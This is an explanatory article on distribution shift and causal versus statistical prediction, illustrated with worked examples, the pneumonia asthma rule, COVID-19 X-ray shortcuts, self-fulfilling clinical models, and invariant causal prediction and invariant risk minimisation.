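# Whether accurate predictors generalise without causal structure

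## Why an accurate predictor can fail when conditions change

A predictive model is a rule that uses measurements, called inputs, to estimate a quantity that nobody has measured yet, called the target. It might use the pixels of an X-ray to estimate whether a patient has pneumonia, or today's air pressure to predict tomorrow's rain. In machine learning, a computer finds the rule by fitting past examples. Ordinary training, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), chooses from a large family of candidate rules the one with the lowest average error on the training data. Developers then score that rule on examples they kept out of training.

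This procedure has strong theoretical support when the held-out examples come from the same source as the training data. In *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021) point to results guaranteeing that suitable learning algorithms, given enough data, converge to the lowest achievable error. The guarantee holds only if every example, past and future, is drawn independently from one fixed probability distribution (independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d.). A test that meets this condition is called in-distribution.

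The data a model is used on often differ from the data it was trained on, for example after a hospital replaces its scanners, a lender opens in a second country, or a central bank changes its policy. Any such difference is a distribution shift, and a test on differently drawn data is out-of-distribution (OOD). A domain is a single setting from which data come, such as one hospital, state or camera. The usual measure of damage is the shift gap, which is accuracy in the new domain minus accuracy in the training domain.

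Researchers in causal inference have long argued that only a causal model will keep working when conditions change. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of storks, whose numbers predict human birth rates in Europe reasonably well, even though changing the stork population would not change the birth rate. For prediction under distribution shift, a table in their review marks purely statistical models "no" and causal models "yes", but each answer holds only under certain conditions.

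### The kinds of shift

The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of every combination of inputs X and target Y. It can be written as P(X) · P(Y | X), the frequency of each input times the frequency of each target value given that input, or as P(Y) · P(X | Y). *On Causal and Anticausal Learning* (Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues, 2012) examines what happens when one factor changes and the other stays the same. In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. This happens when a risk score based on age is used in a town with an older population, where a seventy-year-old has the same risk as a seventy-year-old anywhere else. In prior probability shift, or label shift, P(Y) changes but P(X | Y) does not. In concept drift, the relation between input and target changes.

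Covariate shift can make a predictor less accurate even though the right answer for each input stays the same. Schölkopf and colleagues noted in 2012 that a method with finite data tends to favour a simple function that fits well where training inputs were common. That function may fit poorly where the new inputs lie. Accuracy on the new inputs therefore depends heavily on the method's inductive bias, which is the kind of function it tends to choose when the data leave several possible.

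Label shift causes errors differently, through a change in how common the outcome is. Suppose a disease produces a certain symptom in 90 per cent of the people who have it, 10 per cent of healthy people also show the symptom, and one person in ten has the disease. A person with the symptom then has a 50 per cent chance of being ill. If the disease becomes rarer, affecting one person in a hundred, with no change in the biology, that chance falls to about 8 per cent. A model that learned "50 per cent" now overestimates the risk sixfold. Anyone who knows the new frequency can correct the estimate with Bayes' rule, because the symptom is still as common as before among both ill and healthy people. The model's original percentage alone is not enough to make this correction.

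The symptom here is an anti-causal feature, which is an input that the target influences. A causal feature is an input that influences the target, as smoking influences lung cancer. Predicting causes from their effects is common in machine learning. In handwriting recognition, for example, the writer's intention to write a 7 produces the image, so the label causes the pixels.

A predictor can fail when conditions change because it relies on a spurious correlation, an association between input and target that helps prediction in training but can weaken or reverse in another domain. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a network that has to tell cows from camels. Most of the cows in its training photographs stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network does well by relying on the spurious link between cows and grass and classifying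 green landscapes as cows, but it then fails on a cow standing on a beach. An invariant relation between inputs and target, by contrast, stays the same from one domain to the next. Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation to search for such relations.

### One distribution, two causal models

A causal model describes how the data came about, in addition to their joint distribution. It has a graph, with an arrow from each variable to every variable it directly influences, and a mechanism for each variable, which is the rule (usually with some noise) that determines its value from its direct causes. An intervention is a change from outside to a variable or its mechanism. *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) uses the standard notation do(X = x) for forcing X to take the value x. To work out the result, one replaces the mechanism that normally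 produces X with the fixed value and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

Predictive accuracy cannot show which causal graph is right. In one model, X causes Y. X has mean 0 and variance 1, and Y = X + noise, where X and the noise are Gaussian (bell-shaped) and the noise has variance 1. Y then has variance 2, and its covariance with X is 1. In a second model, Y causes X. Y has mean 0 and variance 2, and X = 0.5·Y + noise, where the noise is Gaussian with variance 0.5. X again has variance 1, and the covariance is again 1. The two variances and the covariance fully describe a pair of Gaussian variables with zero means, so both models generate data with the same distribution. In both, the best prediction of Y from X is X itself, with a mean squared error of 1. But if an intervention sets X to 3, Y will average 3 in the first model and 0 in the second.

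Schölkopf and colleagues explained in 2012 that, with no restriction on the mechanisms, a two-variable causal model is so flexible that data from one distribution cannot determine which variable causes the other. Additional assumptions can make this possible. For example, if the effect is a function of the cause plus noise, a given joint distribution fits the model in at most one direction, with a few exceptions such as the linear Gaussian case.

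Data from several domains also help. Suppose X causes Y, where Y is X plus noise of variance 1, and the variance of X rises from 1 to 4. Only the variance of X changes in the causal model, but all three parameters change in the reversed model, which predicts X from Y: the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, the coefficient on Y from 0.5 to 0.8, and the noise variance from 0.5 to 0.8. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) states the general principle that changing one mechanism alters many terms at once in a factorisation that does not follow the causal graph. *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis* (2022) bases a search method on this principle, counting how many of a candidate graph's conditional distributions change between domains. The method assumes that real shifts come from changes in only some of the mechanisms.

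### Why causes should travel better

All of this assumes that mechanisms are separate, so that one can change while the others stay the same. The idea has roots in econometrics. *Invariance, Causality and Robustness* (Bühlmann, 2018) credits the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo, writing in 1943, with recognising that causal variables give invariant relations. Haavelmo called this kind of durability autonomy and explained it with a car. A driver on a flat, dry road can establish a very accurate relation between pressure on the throttle and speed. That relation has little autonomy because it no longer holds on a hill or with a worn engine, whereas the physical laws governing the engine's parts still hold on the hill.

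In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that an equation in a macroeconomic model can forecast well for years under a settled policy and still mislead about a new one. Governments at the time compared untried policies using relations estimated from past data, such as the trade-off between inflation and unemployment. Lucas's objection, known as the Lucas critique, was that these relations depended on what firms and workers expected, and that people form their expectations partly from the policy in force. A new policy would therefore change the relations used to evaluate it.

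The computer scientist Judea Pearl later gave the idea its general mathematical form, in which an intervention replaces one mechanism in a graph and leaves the rest unchanged. The case for causal predictors follows from this. If mechanisms are separate, changing any mechanism except the target's own does not alter the relation between the target and its direct causes. A predictor that also uses other variables depends on further mechanisms, and an intervention can change those by any amount.

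Bühlmann shows that, among linear models, the one with the causal coefficients has the smallest worst-case average squared error across all the environments the predictor might meet. This holds if the change of environment neither acts directly on the target nor alters the mechanism that leads from the inputs to the target. *Invariance & Causal Representation Learning* (2023) adds that a linear causal predictor is the only predictor that achieves this minimum when the environments include interventions of arbitrary strength on every variable except the target. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, add that the inputs must contain all the direct causes of the target, a requirement that is easy to overlook in practice and that a database is rarely known to meet.

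### An example with four changes

One can check the argument by hand using a small model from Arjovsky and colleagues, with the variances of X1 and both noise terms set to 1. X1 has mean 0, Y = X1 + noise, and X2 = Y + noise. Suppose X1 is a patient's exposure to a pathogen, Y is the severity of the illness, and X2 is a blood test that responds to the illness. X1 is then a cause of the target, Y, and X2 is an effect of it.

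Least squares, the standard method of fitting by minimising the average squared error, gives both inputs a weight of 0.5. The prediction is then X1 plus half the noise in Y plus half the noise in X2. It differs from Y by half the noise in Y minus half the noise in X2, so the mean squared error is 1/4 + 1/4 = 0.5. The best rule that uses the cause alone predicts Y = X1, which misses all of the noise in Y and has a mean squared error of 1. The blood test improves the prediction because, unlike the exposure, it carries information about how ill this particular patient became.

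Now fix both rules as they stand and change one mechanism at a time.

| What changes | Error using both inputs | Error using the cause alone |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 1 |
| The spread of X1, by any amount | 0.5 | 1 |
| The noise in X2, to variance v | (1 + v)/4 | 1 |
| X2 reverses sign: X2 = −Y + noise | 3.5 | 1 |
| Y's own mechanism: Y = 2·X1 + noise | 0.75 | 2 |

More varied exposures among patients don't change either error, because X1 cancels out of both. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) describes the general case, in which the domain affects only the distribution of the causes, and the mechanisms from causes to target and from target to effects stay the same. A statistical predictor without causal knowledge is just as accurate after such a shift, so it is too strong to say that statistical models never generalise to new conditions.

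A cheaper, noisier test kit makes the rule with both inputs less accurate, but that rule still beats the one without the test until the variance of the test's noise triples, to v = 3. If a laboratory starts to report its results on a reversed scale, the error of the rule with both inputs rises to 3.5, seven times its original value. The test is still as informative as before, but the old weights no longer fit the reversed scale. Refitting on new data would give weights of 0.5 and −0.5 and bring the error back to 0.5.

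In the last row, a new strain doubles the effect of exposure, and the rule with both inputs ends with less than half the error of the causal rule. Its error also rises less from its starting level. The causal rule has no input that reflects patients being sicker than before, whereas the blood test measures an effect of the illness and so picks up part of the change. This shift violates the conditions of Bühlmann's theorem, so the result does not contradict it. But changes in how the target comes about are not unusual, and Lucas described one.

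The theorem allows interventions of any size. Suppose a predictor gives X1 a weight of a and X2 a weight of b, and an intervention sets the inputs to x1 and x2. The mean squared error is then 1 + ((1 − a)·x1 − b·x2)². This is always 1 if a = 1 and b = 0, but with any other weights, some choice of x1 and x2 makes it arbitrarily large. Arjovsky and colleagues consider an environment that sets X2 to a million, where the rule with equal weights has an error of about 250 billion. How much this matters depends on whether anything in practice would change a blood test result that much.

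When changes are milder, the causal rule can be the less accurate choice, as Nastl and Hardt stress. In their synthetic experiments, causal features gave the best accuracy in the new domain only when the shift was strong. A compromise between the two rules in the table can also do better than either. At v = 3, where both have an error of 1, a rule with weights of 0.75 on the exposure and 0.25 on the test has an error of 0.75. When nothing changes, its error is 0.625, compared with 0.5 for the better of the two rules. Bühlmann describes a method called anchor regression that makes this kind of compromise deliberately. The user decides how large a shift to guard against, and the method minimises the worst error over shifts up to that size. Ordinary least squares is a special case. Choosing the size is hard because the training data may not show what future shifts to expect.

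### When held-out accuracy leaves the choice open

In the blood-test example, the risky input improves accuracy on the training distribution, so a learner that minimises training error has to use it. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call this a structural failure and distinguish it from underspecification, a problem they consider neglected. A training procedure is underspecified when it could return many predictors with equally good held-out accuracy. Some of these may work well under new conditions and others badly, but held-out accuracy cannot distinguish them, so arbitrary factors determine which one the procedure returns.

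The simplest example D'Amour and colleagues give is a simulated epidemic. The model divides a population into susceptible, infected and recovered people. Its two unknowns are the transmission rate β and the average number of days D that a person stays infectious. Early on, when nearly everyone is susceptible, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early data can be used to estimate only that difference. A β of 0.3 per day with a D of 10 days gives a growth rate of 0.2 per day, and so does a β of 0.7 with a D of 2. Under the standard equations, the first epidemic peaks with about 30 per cent of the population infected at once and the second with under 5 per cent. D'Amour and colleagues found fits that matched the observed infections identically but predicted peaks that differed by orders of magnitude. Which forecast they got depended on the value of D at which the fitting started.

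In this case, the right causal structure did not guarantee an accurate forecast. The researchers fitted the same model that had generated the simulated data, so every mechanism had the right form. The forecast still failed because changes in two of the model's parameters could offset each other. Epidemiologists deal with this problem by using outside knowledge, such as clinical data on how long patients remain infectious.

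The same thing happens in large neural networks. D'Amour and colleagues trained fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on the photograph collection ImageNet, varying only the random seed that sets the starting values. On held-out photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 per cent accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7 per cent, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs did not reliably predict its score on the corrupted ones. Larger models, pre-trained on a much bigger image collection, did far better on average but also varied. On photographs with reduced contrast, they averaged 46.2 per cent with a standard deviation of 1.9 points, compared with 0.1 on ordinary photographs. However, the fall from 76 to 20 per cent was common to all the ResNets, and the seed changed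 their scores on the pixelated photographs by only a few points.

Linear models can also fail when conditions change. In genetics, many variants occur together so often that it is hard to tell from one population's data which of them matter. D'Amour and colleagues built 1,000 linear scores to predict pressure inside the eye, each using a different selection from these groups of variants. The scores performed about equally well on British participants in the UK Biobank, a large medical database, but their performance differed much more on participants outside that group. The rank correlation between a score's performance in the two groups was only 0.135.

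In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a learned rule a shortcut if it works on the benchmark but fails elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons in the other two corners. At least three rules solve the task: the network could use shape, the number of white pixels (the moons are smaller), or location. All three also work on a held-out set with the same layout, so testing on that set cannot show which one the network learned. It had learned to use location, and it did no better than guessing once the experimenters moved the shapes.

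Geirhos and colleagues say in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters across the whole picture, could not have taken this shortcut. A different inductive bias was therefore enough to rule out the bad rule, without a causal graph of stars and moons. Choosing that bias did, however, require knowing beforehand that location should not matter. Geirhos and colleagues consider larger data sets a less dependable remedy, because even very large ones contain systematic biases that a network can exploit.

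### Causal structure and internal consistency

Some versions of the argument require a coherent world model instead of a full causal model. A world model represents the states of a domain and how they change, and can be used for more than the task it was learned from. One sign of coherence is that the model's answers agree with one another. A forecaster who gives a candidate a 70 per cent chance of winning and a 40 per cent chance of not winning has contradicted himself, and the contradiction is visible before the election. Researchers have built formal tests of this kind of consistency, which are attractive because they don't require knowing the correct answers.

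A model's predictions can agree with each other without being true or reflecting the correct causal structure. A forecaster who gives an event a 70% chance of happening and a 30% chance of not happening is consistent but may be badly wrong. Two Gaussian models, one with X → Y and the other with Y → X, can fit the same data and each be consistent, but at most one gives the right result for do(X = 3). An inconsistent model must be wrong somewhere, though possibly only in cases its users never encounter.

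Recent papers make stronger claims for structure than Haavelmo did. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent that can adapt to a large enough set of interventions must have learned an approximate causal model. Rocha, Dutra and colleagues argue in *Exactness at Inference* (2026) that a model generalises outside its training distribution only when it computes something structurally equivalent to the process that generated the data. Their argument relies on the geometry of common neural networks, which compute functions made of straight pieces. Such a network can fit a curve closely where it has data, but beyond the data it continues in a straight line while the curve bends away.

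That is a real limit, but Rocha and colleagues state that their criterion concerns exactness and that a highly accurate model can fail it. People who use forecasts usually need a tolerable error across the conditions they will meet. By that standard, the rule that weights exposure and the blood test equally does better than the causal rule under three of the four changes, provided the variance of the test's noise stays below 3, but it fails disastrously under the fourth. Algebra cannot show how often real changes resemble the fourth. Finding out would require a record, for each of a set of actual predictors, of what changed between training and use, whether its accuracy held up, and whether causal or consistent structure affected the result.

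## Hospital models that were accurate for the wrong reasons

In the 1990s, a group of doctors and computer scientists in Pittsburgh wanted a model that would estimate a pneumonia patient's risk of dying, using what a doctor could learn when the patient arrived. Hospitals could then admit high-risk patients and send low-risk ones home. Pneumonia had put more than 900,000 Americans in hospital in 1987, at a cost of over $3 billion, and patients with mild cases would usually have been more comfortable at home.

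*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight methods of estimating a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The data covered 14,199 adults admitted to 78 hospitals with pneumonia, about 11 per cent of whom died. Each record held 46 facts, such as age, breathing rate, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. The researchers fitted every model to a random 70 per cent of the patients and tested it on the rest. The methods included logistic regression (which adds up weighted inputs and converts the total to a probability), a small neural network, a program that learned if-then rules, and two methods that search data for a causal graph.

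The main score was the death rate among the patients a model had picked out as likely survivors. When each model picked out about 30 per cent of the patients, fewer than 1.5 per cent of them died. Across the range tested, no two models differed by more than one percentage point. Cooper and colleagues calculated that showing a reliable difference between logistic regression and the other models would take between 27,000 and 2.6 million patients. The two causal methods needed fewer inputs, nine and six, but neither had the lowest error at any level. This is unsurprising because the test patients were like those in training, and for such patients, causal graphs that fit the data equally well make the same predictions.

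### The asthma rule

Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, later reported that the rule-learning program had found that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients in one of the project's data sets. The pattern was real, and according to Caruana and colleagues it arose because hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their death rate fell below the average. Without hospital care, their risk would have been much higher. This explanation is plausible, but the paper reports no test of it, and the 46 inputs do not include the treatment each patient received.

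The researchers already knew that their data had this kind of weakness. Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues (1995) warned in *The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* that training a model only on hospital patients means assuming that those at low risk in hospital would also be at low risk at home. The asthma rule identified a specific group of patients for whom this assumption was probably false.

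The asthma rule also kept the neural network out of a planned clinical trial. On one of the data sets, neural networks had clearly beaten logistic regression, with an AUC of 0.86 against 0.77. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. Nobody could read the asthma rule off the network's weights, but the team reasoned that the network must have learned it because the rule learner had. They knew of ways to repair this, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about what else the network might have learned. If pregnant women also received more aggressive treatment, for example, it might have learned to rate them as lower-risk. Logistic regression had picked up the asthma pattern too,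 but the team could see the weight responsible and change it.

Twenty years later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients with a model that people can inspect. It is a generalised additive model with pairwise interactions, which computes

log-odds of death = baseline + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + a few terms that each combine two inputs.

Each f is a curve that the computer fits to the data, which a doctor can view as a graph. The asthma graph sloped the wrong way. So did the graphs for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, a problem nobody had noticed in the 1990s. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these patients also received earlier or more aggressive care. Being readable did not make the model less accurate. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for random forests, a method that averages many decision trees. In an abstract for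 a 2017 meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana rated it as accurate as the best of the old neural networks.

A doctor who spots the problem in the asthma graph can repair such a model by flattening the graph or redrawing it to slope upwards. The data include nobody who stayed at home, so they can't show how steep the new slope should be, and the correction has to come from medical knowledge.

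Asthma also differs from the green pasture that misleads a cow classifier because it affected the outcome. It made pneumonia more dangerous, but it also led doctors to provide intensive care, which made death less likely. In the hospital data, the second effect was larger. A method that kept only causal features would therefore have kept asthma, with the same misleading sign. The missing input was the treatment, a direct cause of the outcome.

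### Predicting and deciding

An example with invented numbers shows what would have gone wrong. A hospital gives intensive care to 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma, and 50 of them die. It treats another 1,000 patients on ordinary wards, and 100 of them die. A model trained on these records correctly predicts a 5 per cent risk of death for the first group and 10 per cent for the second. The hospital then starts sending home everyone whose predicted risk is below 8 per cent. Asthma patients have a 20 per cent risk without intensive care, so 200 of the next 1,000 die instead of 50.

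The model had estimated P(death | asthma), the death rate among asthma patients given the care they were then receiving. To decide whether to treat them at home, the hospital needed P(death | asthma, do(care = home)), the death rate if it sent those same patients home. No amount of extra data from the same hospital would turn the first quantity into the second. Cooper and colleagues found that their neural network stopped improving noticeably after about 3,000 training patients.

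A model can therefore predict accurately at another hospital with the same practice, yet become wrong once people use it to change that practice. In the example, a second hospital that also sends asthma patients to intensive care would observe a 5 per cent death rate, so the model would pass external validation, a test on data from a new site. It would still be dangerous to use the model to decide which patients to send home.

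Monitoring would catch this mistake, although only after the deaths. Over the 2,000 patients, the model's AUC falls from 0.59 to 0.40, which is worse than guessing, because the patients it ranks as safest now die most often. Other harmful models can't be caught this way because their AUC doesn't fall.

### Harm that improves the score

*When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer dying patients because of its side effects. The centre gives it only to the patients a model predicts will live longest. The model relies on how fast the tumour grows, since patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiation, so the centre withholds radiotherapy from the patients it would have helped.

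Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half the patients have slow-growing tumours and that 60 per cent of these survive for six months with or without radiotherapy. Of the patients with fast-growing tumours, 40 per cent survive that long with treatment and 20 per cent without it. When everyone received radiotherapy, the model's AUC was 0.60. Under the new policy, 200 more of every 1,000 patients with fast-growing tumours die within six months. The AUC rises to 0.71 because using the model to decide treatment has widened the gap in survival between the two groups.

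Van Amsterdam and colleagues call a model self-fulfilling if its AUC stays the same or rises once people act on it. They use a simple setting to work out when such a model is also harmful. The model uses one yes-or-no feature, which splits patients into two groups. Before the model is introduced, doctors treat either everyone or no one. Afterwards, they treat only the patients on one side of a risk threshold, and the mix of patients stays the same. Treatment therefore changes for only one group, so a change in AUC shows whether that group did better or worse.

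| Who gets the treatment under the model | Who got it before | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients with a good predicted outcome | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients at high risk | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The cancer centre belongs in the first row and the asthma example in the third. A rising score accompanies harm in half of the rows and benefit in the other half, so the score alone doesn't show whether a model helps or harms. The conditions don't include the model's accuracy on past data, so even an excellent external validation gives no assurance that using the model will help. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models at ordinary sizes of treatment effect, some with a rise in AUC of more than 0.1.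 The problem therefore doesn't depend on extreme assumptions, but the simulations don't measure how often it occurs in hospitals, where policies before a model's arrival are rarely as uniform as "treat everyone".

Doctors also check calibration, meaning that about 20 per cent of the patients given a 20 per cent risk have the outcome. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after its introduction, then either it changed nobody's treatment or it changed treatment only where treatment makes no difference. A useful model must therefore lose calibration. If patients with a high predicted risk of a heart attack start taking cholesterol-lowering drugs, fewer of them should have heart attacks than the model predicted. In the radiotherapy example, outcomes are worse than predicted, with 20 per cent survival instead of 40. The direction of the gap is a clue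 to whether the model helped or harmed patients, but other treatments or the patients themselves may also have changed over the same period.

### X-ray models at new hospitals

The pneumonia data came from 78 hospitals, but the random split put patients from the same hospitals in both the training and test sets, so the test could not measure how well the models would work at a new hospital. The heart-rate graph in Caruana's model suggests a possible problem. The recorded rate was zero for 91 per cent of patients, because the database entered zero for any normal or missing value, and no patient had a recorded rate between 40 and 120. If another hospital entered the actual rate for a patient with a healthy pulse, the model would have no training data in that range.

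Differences in how hospitals produce and label their data led to a much larger failure early in the COVID-19 pandemic, when several research groups reported that neural networks could detect the disease on chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a model from the same kind of data. Their 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients came from an online collection drawn largely from figures in scientific papers, while the 112,120 X-rays without COVID-19 came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly, even if it was medically irrelevant.

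The networks scored highly on held-out images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia in Spain. Networks trained on the Spanish images also did much worse when tested on the first collection, even though the Spanish images with and without COVID-19 came from one region. DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations. Simpler networks did no better at the new site. The gap also did not close when they counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease in it, so different definitions of a case are unlikely to explain the gap.

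To find out what the networks relied on, the researchers first computed saliency maps, which mark the pixels that most affect a model's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the edges of the image, the outline of the heart and the letters that technicians place on an X-ray to mark left and right. The researchers then trained a second kind of network to make healthy patients' X-rays look like those of COVID-19 patients, and the reverse. It changed the cloudiness of the lungs, a real sign of the disease, but it also added and removed the letters and changed the image borders.

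Editing the images directly gave the clearest evidence. The researchers swapped the left-right markers between an image of a healthy patient and one of an infected patient. The odds of COVID-19 that the model gave rose about a millionfold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of about 280 for the infected one. Of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size, at most four had a bigger effect. Moving a healthy patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, raised the odds about 700-fold. These figures come from single examples, so they show that the model used these cues but don't measure how much of its overall accuracy depended on them.

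A test at a new hospital can also miss a shortcut. Networks could recognise a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam at both sites, and patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in both collections. A model that relied on these cues would keep some of its accuracy in Spain for reasons unconnected with the lungs. DeGrave and colleagues conclude that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. When the study appeared in a journal, the researchers' department at the University of Washington, the Allen School (2021), announced that the models "ignored clinically significant indicators", a stronger claim than the saliency maps support.

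The training data were close to a worst case, so the size of the drop is a poor guide to medical models in general. Better data can remove some shortcuts without any causal model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) used classifiers designed to detect a single irrelevant property of an image. These classifiers could tell positive from negative X-rays by sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular collection put together by computer scientists, but not in three collections curated by medical professionals. DeGrave's Spanish COVID-19 images came from one of those three, and they still allowed shortcuts when paired with images of healthy patients from elsewhere. More data of the same kind may not help, according to *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025). It names shortcut learning as a major reason why a review one year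 into the pandemic found no X-ray or scan models fit for clinical use.

### Is retraining enough?

Many researchers think that hospitals can manage these problems without causal models, by monitoring a model's accuracy and updating it on local data when accuracy falls. Van Amsterdam and colleagues disagree, but report that calls for this approach are common and that guidance from American and European medical regulators also concentrates on predictive performance. There is a good case for the approach, because a model refitted to a hospital's own records will adapt to local scanners, coding habits and patients, even if nobody knows which of these changed. For a forecast that doesn't influence treatment, such as how many beds a ward will need next week, a causal graph would probably add little.

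The difficulty arises when a model's predictions influence the outcomes that the hospital later uses to retrain it. In the radiotherapy example, a model refitted after a year of the new policy would learn that 20 per cent of patients with fast-growing tumours survive for six months. It would be calibrated again, the centre would keep withholding radiotherapy from these patients, and the model would pass every later accuracy check. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes a similar risk with ECMO, a scarce treatment in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a model gives patients who have had stem-cell transplants too low a chance of survival to qualify for ECMO, their survival may get worse because they don't receive it. Nobody would then notice if the technology improved enough that it might have saved them.

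*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests giving less weight in retraining to outcomes that earlier predictions influenced, and using data from patients whom doctors treated despite a poor forecast. This would help, but it requires a record of which decisions the model affected, and it leaves less data to learn from. The patients whom doctors chose to treat may also differ from the rest. Even a prediction that changes no outcomes can hinder learning. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) includes cases in which doctors trust the forecast and stop treatment, and the patient dies as a result but would have died anyway. The records then look the same as those of a patient whom treatment would have saved.

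In 1997, Cooper and colleagues proposed testing a model by giving randomly chosen doctors access to it and comparing how their patients fare with how other doctors' patients fare. Van Amsterdam and colleagues consider a trial of this kind the best evidence that a model is safe to use. The trial needs no causal graph of pneumonia or cancer, and the model can be purely statistical. The trial provides causal evidence about one change of practice, which accuracy scores can't provide. Where such a trial isn't feasible, van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that smaller clinical studies may be the next best option. They also advise researchers who want to improve treatment decisions to consider, from the start, models that predict the outcome under each possible treatment. These models need either data from large randomised trials or records of everything that influenced both the choice of treatment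 and the outcome. Such complete records are hard to get when doctors base their choices partly on bedside observations they never write down.

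## Training for invariance: coloured digits and the DomainBed tests

The pneumonia researchers could recognise the asthma rule as a mistake because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous. For many data sets, nobody has such knowledge about every input, let alone a full causal graph. Researchers have therefore tried to find causal predictors by comparing domains, such as different hospitals. A relation that stays the same at every hospital is more likely to be causal than one that varies.

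Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, turned this idea into a statistical method called invariant causal prediction (ICP). For every possible set of inputs, ICP fits the target separately in each domain and keeps the set if the fitted relation and the leftover errors look the same in every domain. As long as no domain changes the target's mechanism, the set of direct causes will, with high probability, be among the sets it keeps.

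The blood-test example shows how this works. Exposure influences the severity of an illness, which influences a blood test. At hospital A, exposure and both noise terms have variance 1. At hospital B, exposures are more varied (variance 4) and the test kit is noisier (variance 3). Least squares then gives these results:

| Inputs used | Weights at A | Weights at B | Error at A | Error at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
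| None | – | – | 2 | 5 |
| Exposure | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Blood test | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 1.88 |
| Exposure and blood test | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |

Only exposure on its own passes, so ICP finds the cause without a graph. It also rejects the pair of inputs that predicts best at both hospitals.

The method depends on the domains differing in the right ways. If exposures were equally varied at both hospitals, severity would have the same spread at both, and the empty set of inputs would pass too. We could not then conclude that exposure was a cause, because a set without it also passes. In simulations by Arjovsky and colleagues, ICP was conservative in this way and rejected most inputs as direct causes. ICP also fails when the target is noisier in one domain than in another, because even the true causes then leave different errors. Testing every set soon becomes impossible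 as well, because the 46 inputs in the pneumonia data would give about 70 trillion sets. Nor does the method suit photographs, where the inputs are pixels and no set of pixels causes the label "cow".

### Invariant risk minimisation

Arjovsky and colleagues designed invariant risk minimisation (IRM) for data such as images. Where ICP selects inputs, IRM learns a representation Φ, a function that turns the raw input into features. A classifier w then turns the features into a prediction. The objective is to

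minimise the total error of w(Φ(x)) over the training domains, subject to w being the best possible classifier on top of Φ in every one of those domains.

The constraint works because, under the usual measures of error, the best classifier predicts the average target among cases with the same features. One classifier can therefore be best in two domains only if cases with the same features have the same average target in both. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives a short proof that the two conditions are equivalent. A representation that includes the greenness of the background fails the constraint if green pictures show cows 80 per cent of the time in one country and 90 per cent in another. The best classifier in the first country would give the wrong probabilities in the second.

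This is a two-level problem, since checking the constraint means solving another minimisation for each domain, and it is hard to solve directly. The practical version fixes the classifier as multiplication by 1, so that the network's output f(x) is already the prediction, and adds a penalty to the error. It minimises the sum over training domains of

R(f) + λ · (slope of R(w·f) at w = 1)²

where R is the average error in that domain. The slope measures how quickly the error would change if someone stretched or shrank all the predictions slightly. It is zero when no rescaling would help in that domain. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty, and with λ = 0 the method is ordinary ERM.

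The rule that weights exposure and the blood test equally is the best rule at hospital A, and its slope there is zero. At hospital B the noisier test spreads the predictions too widely, so multiplying them by 0.9 would lower the error, and the slope is 1. Only two weightings of the inputs have a slope of zero at both hospitals: predicting severity from exposure alone, and always predicting zero. Always predicting zero has a much larger error, so with a large enough λ, IRM selects the causal rule.

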